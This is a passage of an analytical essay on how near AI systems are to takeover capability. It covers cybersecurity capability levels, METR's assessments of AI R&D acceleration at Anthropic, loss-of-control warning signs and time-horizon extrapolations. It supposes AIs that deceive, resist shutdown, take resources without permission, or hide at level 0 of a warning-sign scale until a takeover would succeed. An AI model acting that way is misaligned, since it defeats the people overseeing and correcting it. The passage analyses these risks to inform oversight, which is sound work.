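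OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. The best intelligence agencies can also break into well-protected systems, but none has come close to controlling the world's weapons. Defenders can also use models like Astra to find flaws before attackers do. Reaching the critical level probably makes some routes to takeover easier, especially for an AI with many copies of itself and allies among the defenders' AIs, but the level doesn't measure whether a model has either.

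The dispute over how much AI speeds up AI research is harder to settle. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR, which spent 11 weeks inside the company checking, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

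METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. It also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment as showing that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

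Even if Cotra is right, the threshold measures the speed of progress, not what a model can do today. At twice the usual speed, abilities that would have taken two years arrive in one. This brings a takeover-capable AI closer but doesn't make current models any better at hiding or holding on to power.

Another approach is to watch AIs for warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission. Its scale runs from level 0, with no signs, to level 5, at which people can no longer correct the system and harm is widespread. Watching for these signs could help people notice misbehaving AIs before they are strong enough to take over. It would work badly against an AI that waited until it was likely to succeed, because such an AI might stay at level 0 until it acted. A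 weak and clumsy model could also show several of the signs without being able to take over anything.

### How far the gap extends

Published results also go out of date quickly. METR's 16-hour figure and the UK institute's network test date from spring, and *AI #196*, a November newsletter by Mowshowitz, mentions newer models, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon. If horizons double every four months, a six-month-old result is too low by a factor of nearly three.

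The choice of measure matters even more. Suppose an AI would have to complete month-long tasks (about 160 hours) 80% of the time before it could run a takeover. Nobody knows whether this would be enough, but it gives the extrapolation an end point. Reaching it would take 5.3 doublings from the four hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview, or about 21 months if each doubling takes four months. It would take 9.2 doublings from Naam's 16 minutes, or a little over three years at the same rate.

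Naam argues that the horizon for real work is also growing much more slowly, at least at 80% success. The evidence from OpenAI's own figures is less clear. If success falls with task length as it does in the table for Mythos Preview, the rises between March and October imply that the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled every four to five months, close to METR's trend. Agents may be getting better at difficult tasks while still failing many easy ones, perhaps because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke. An AI attempting a takeover would have such failures too, unless it could notice and correct them before people did.

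Forecasters who have seen much of the same evidence disagree widely. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. This includes disasters that would fall short of a takeover. Cotra expects that future AIs produced by a full feedback loop in AI research could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about such extreme risks still think they are more likely a few years away than a few months.
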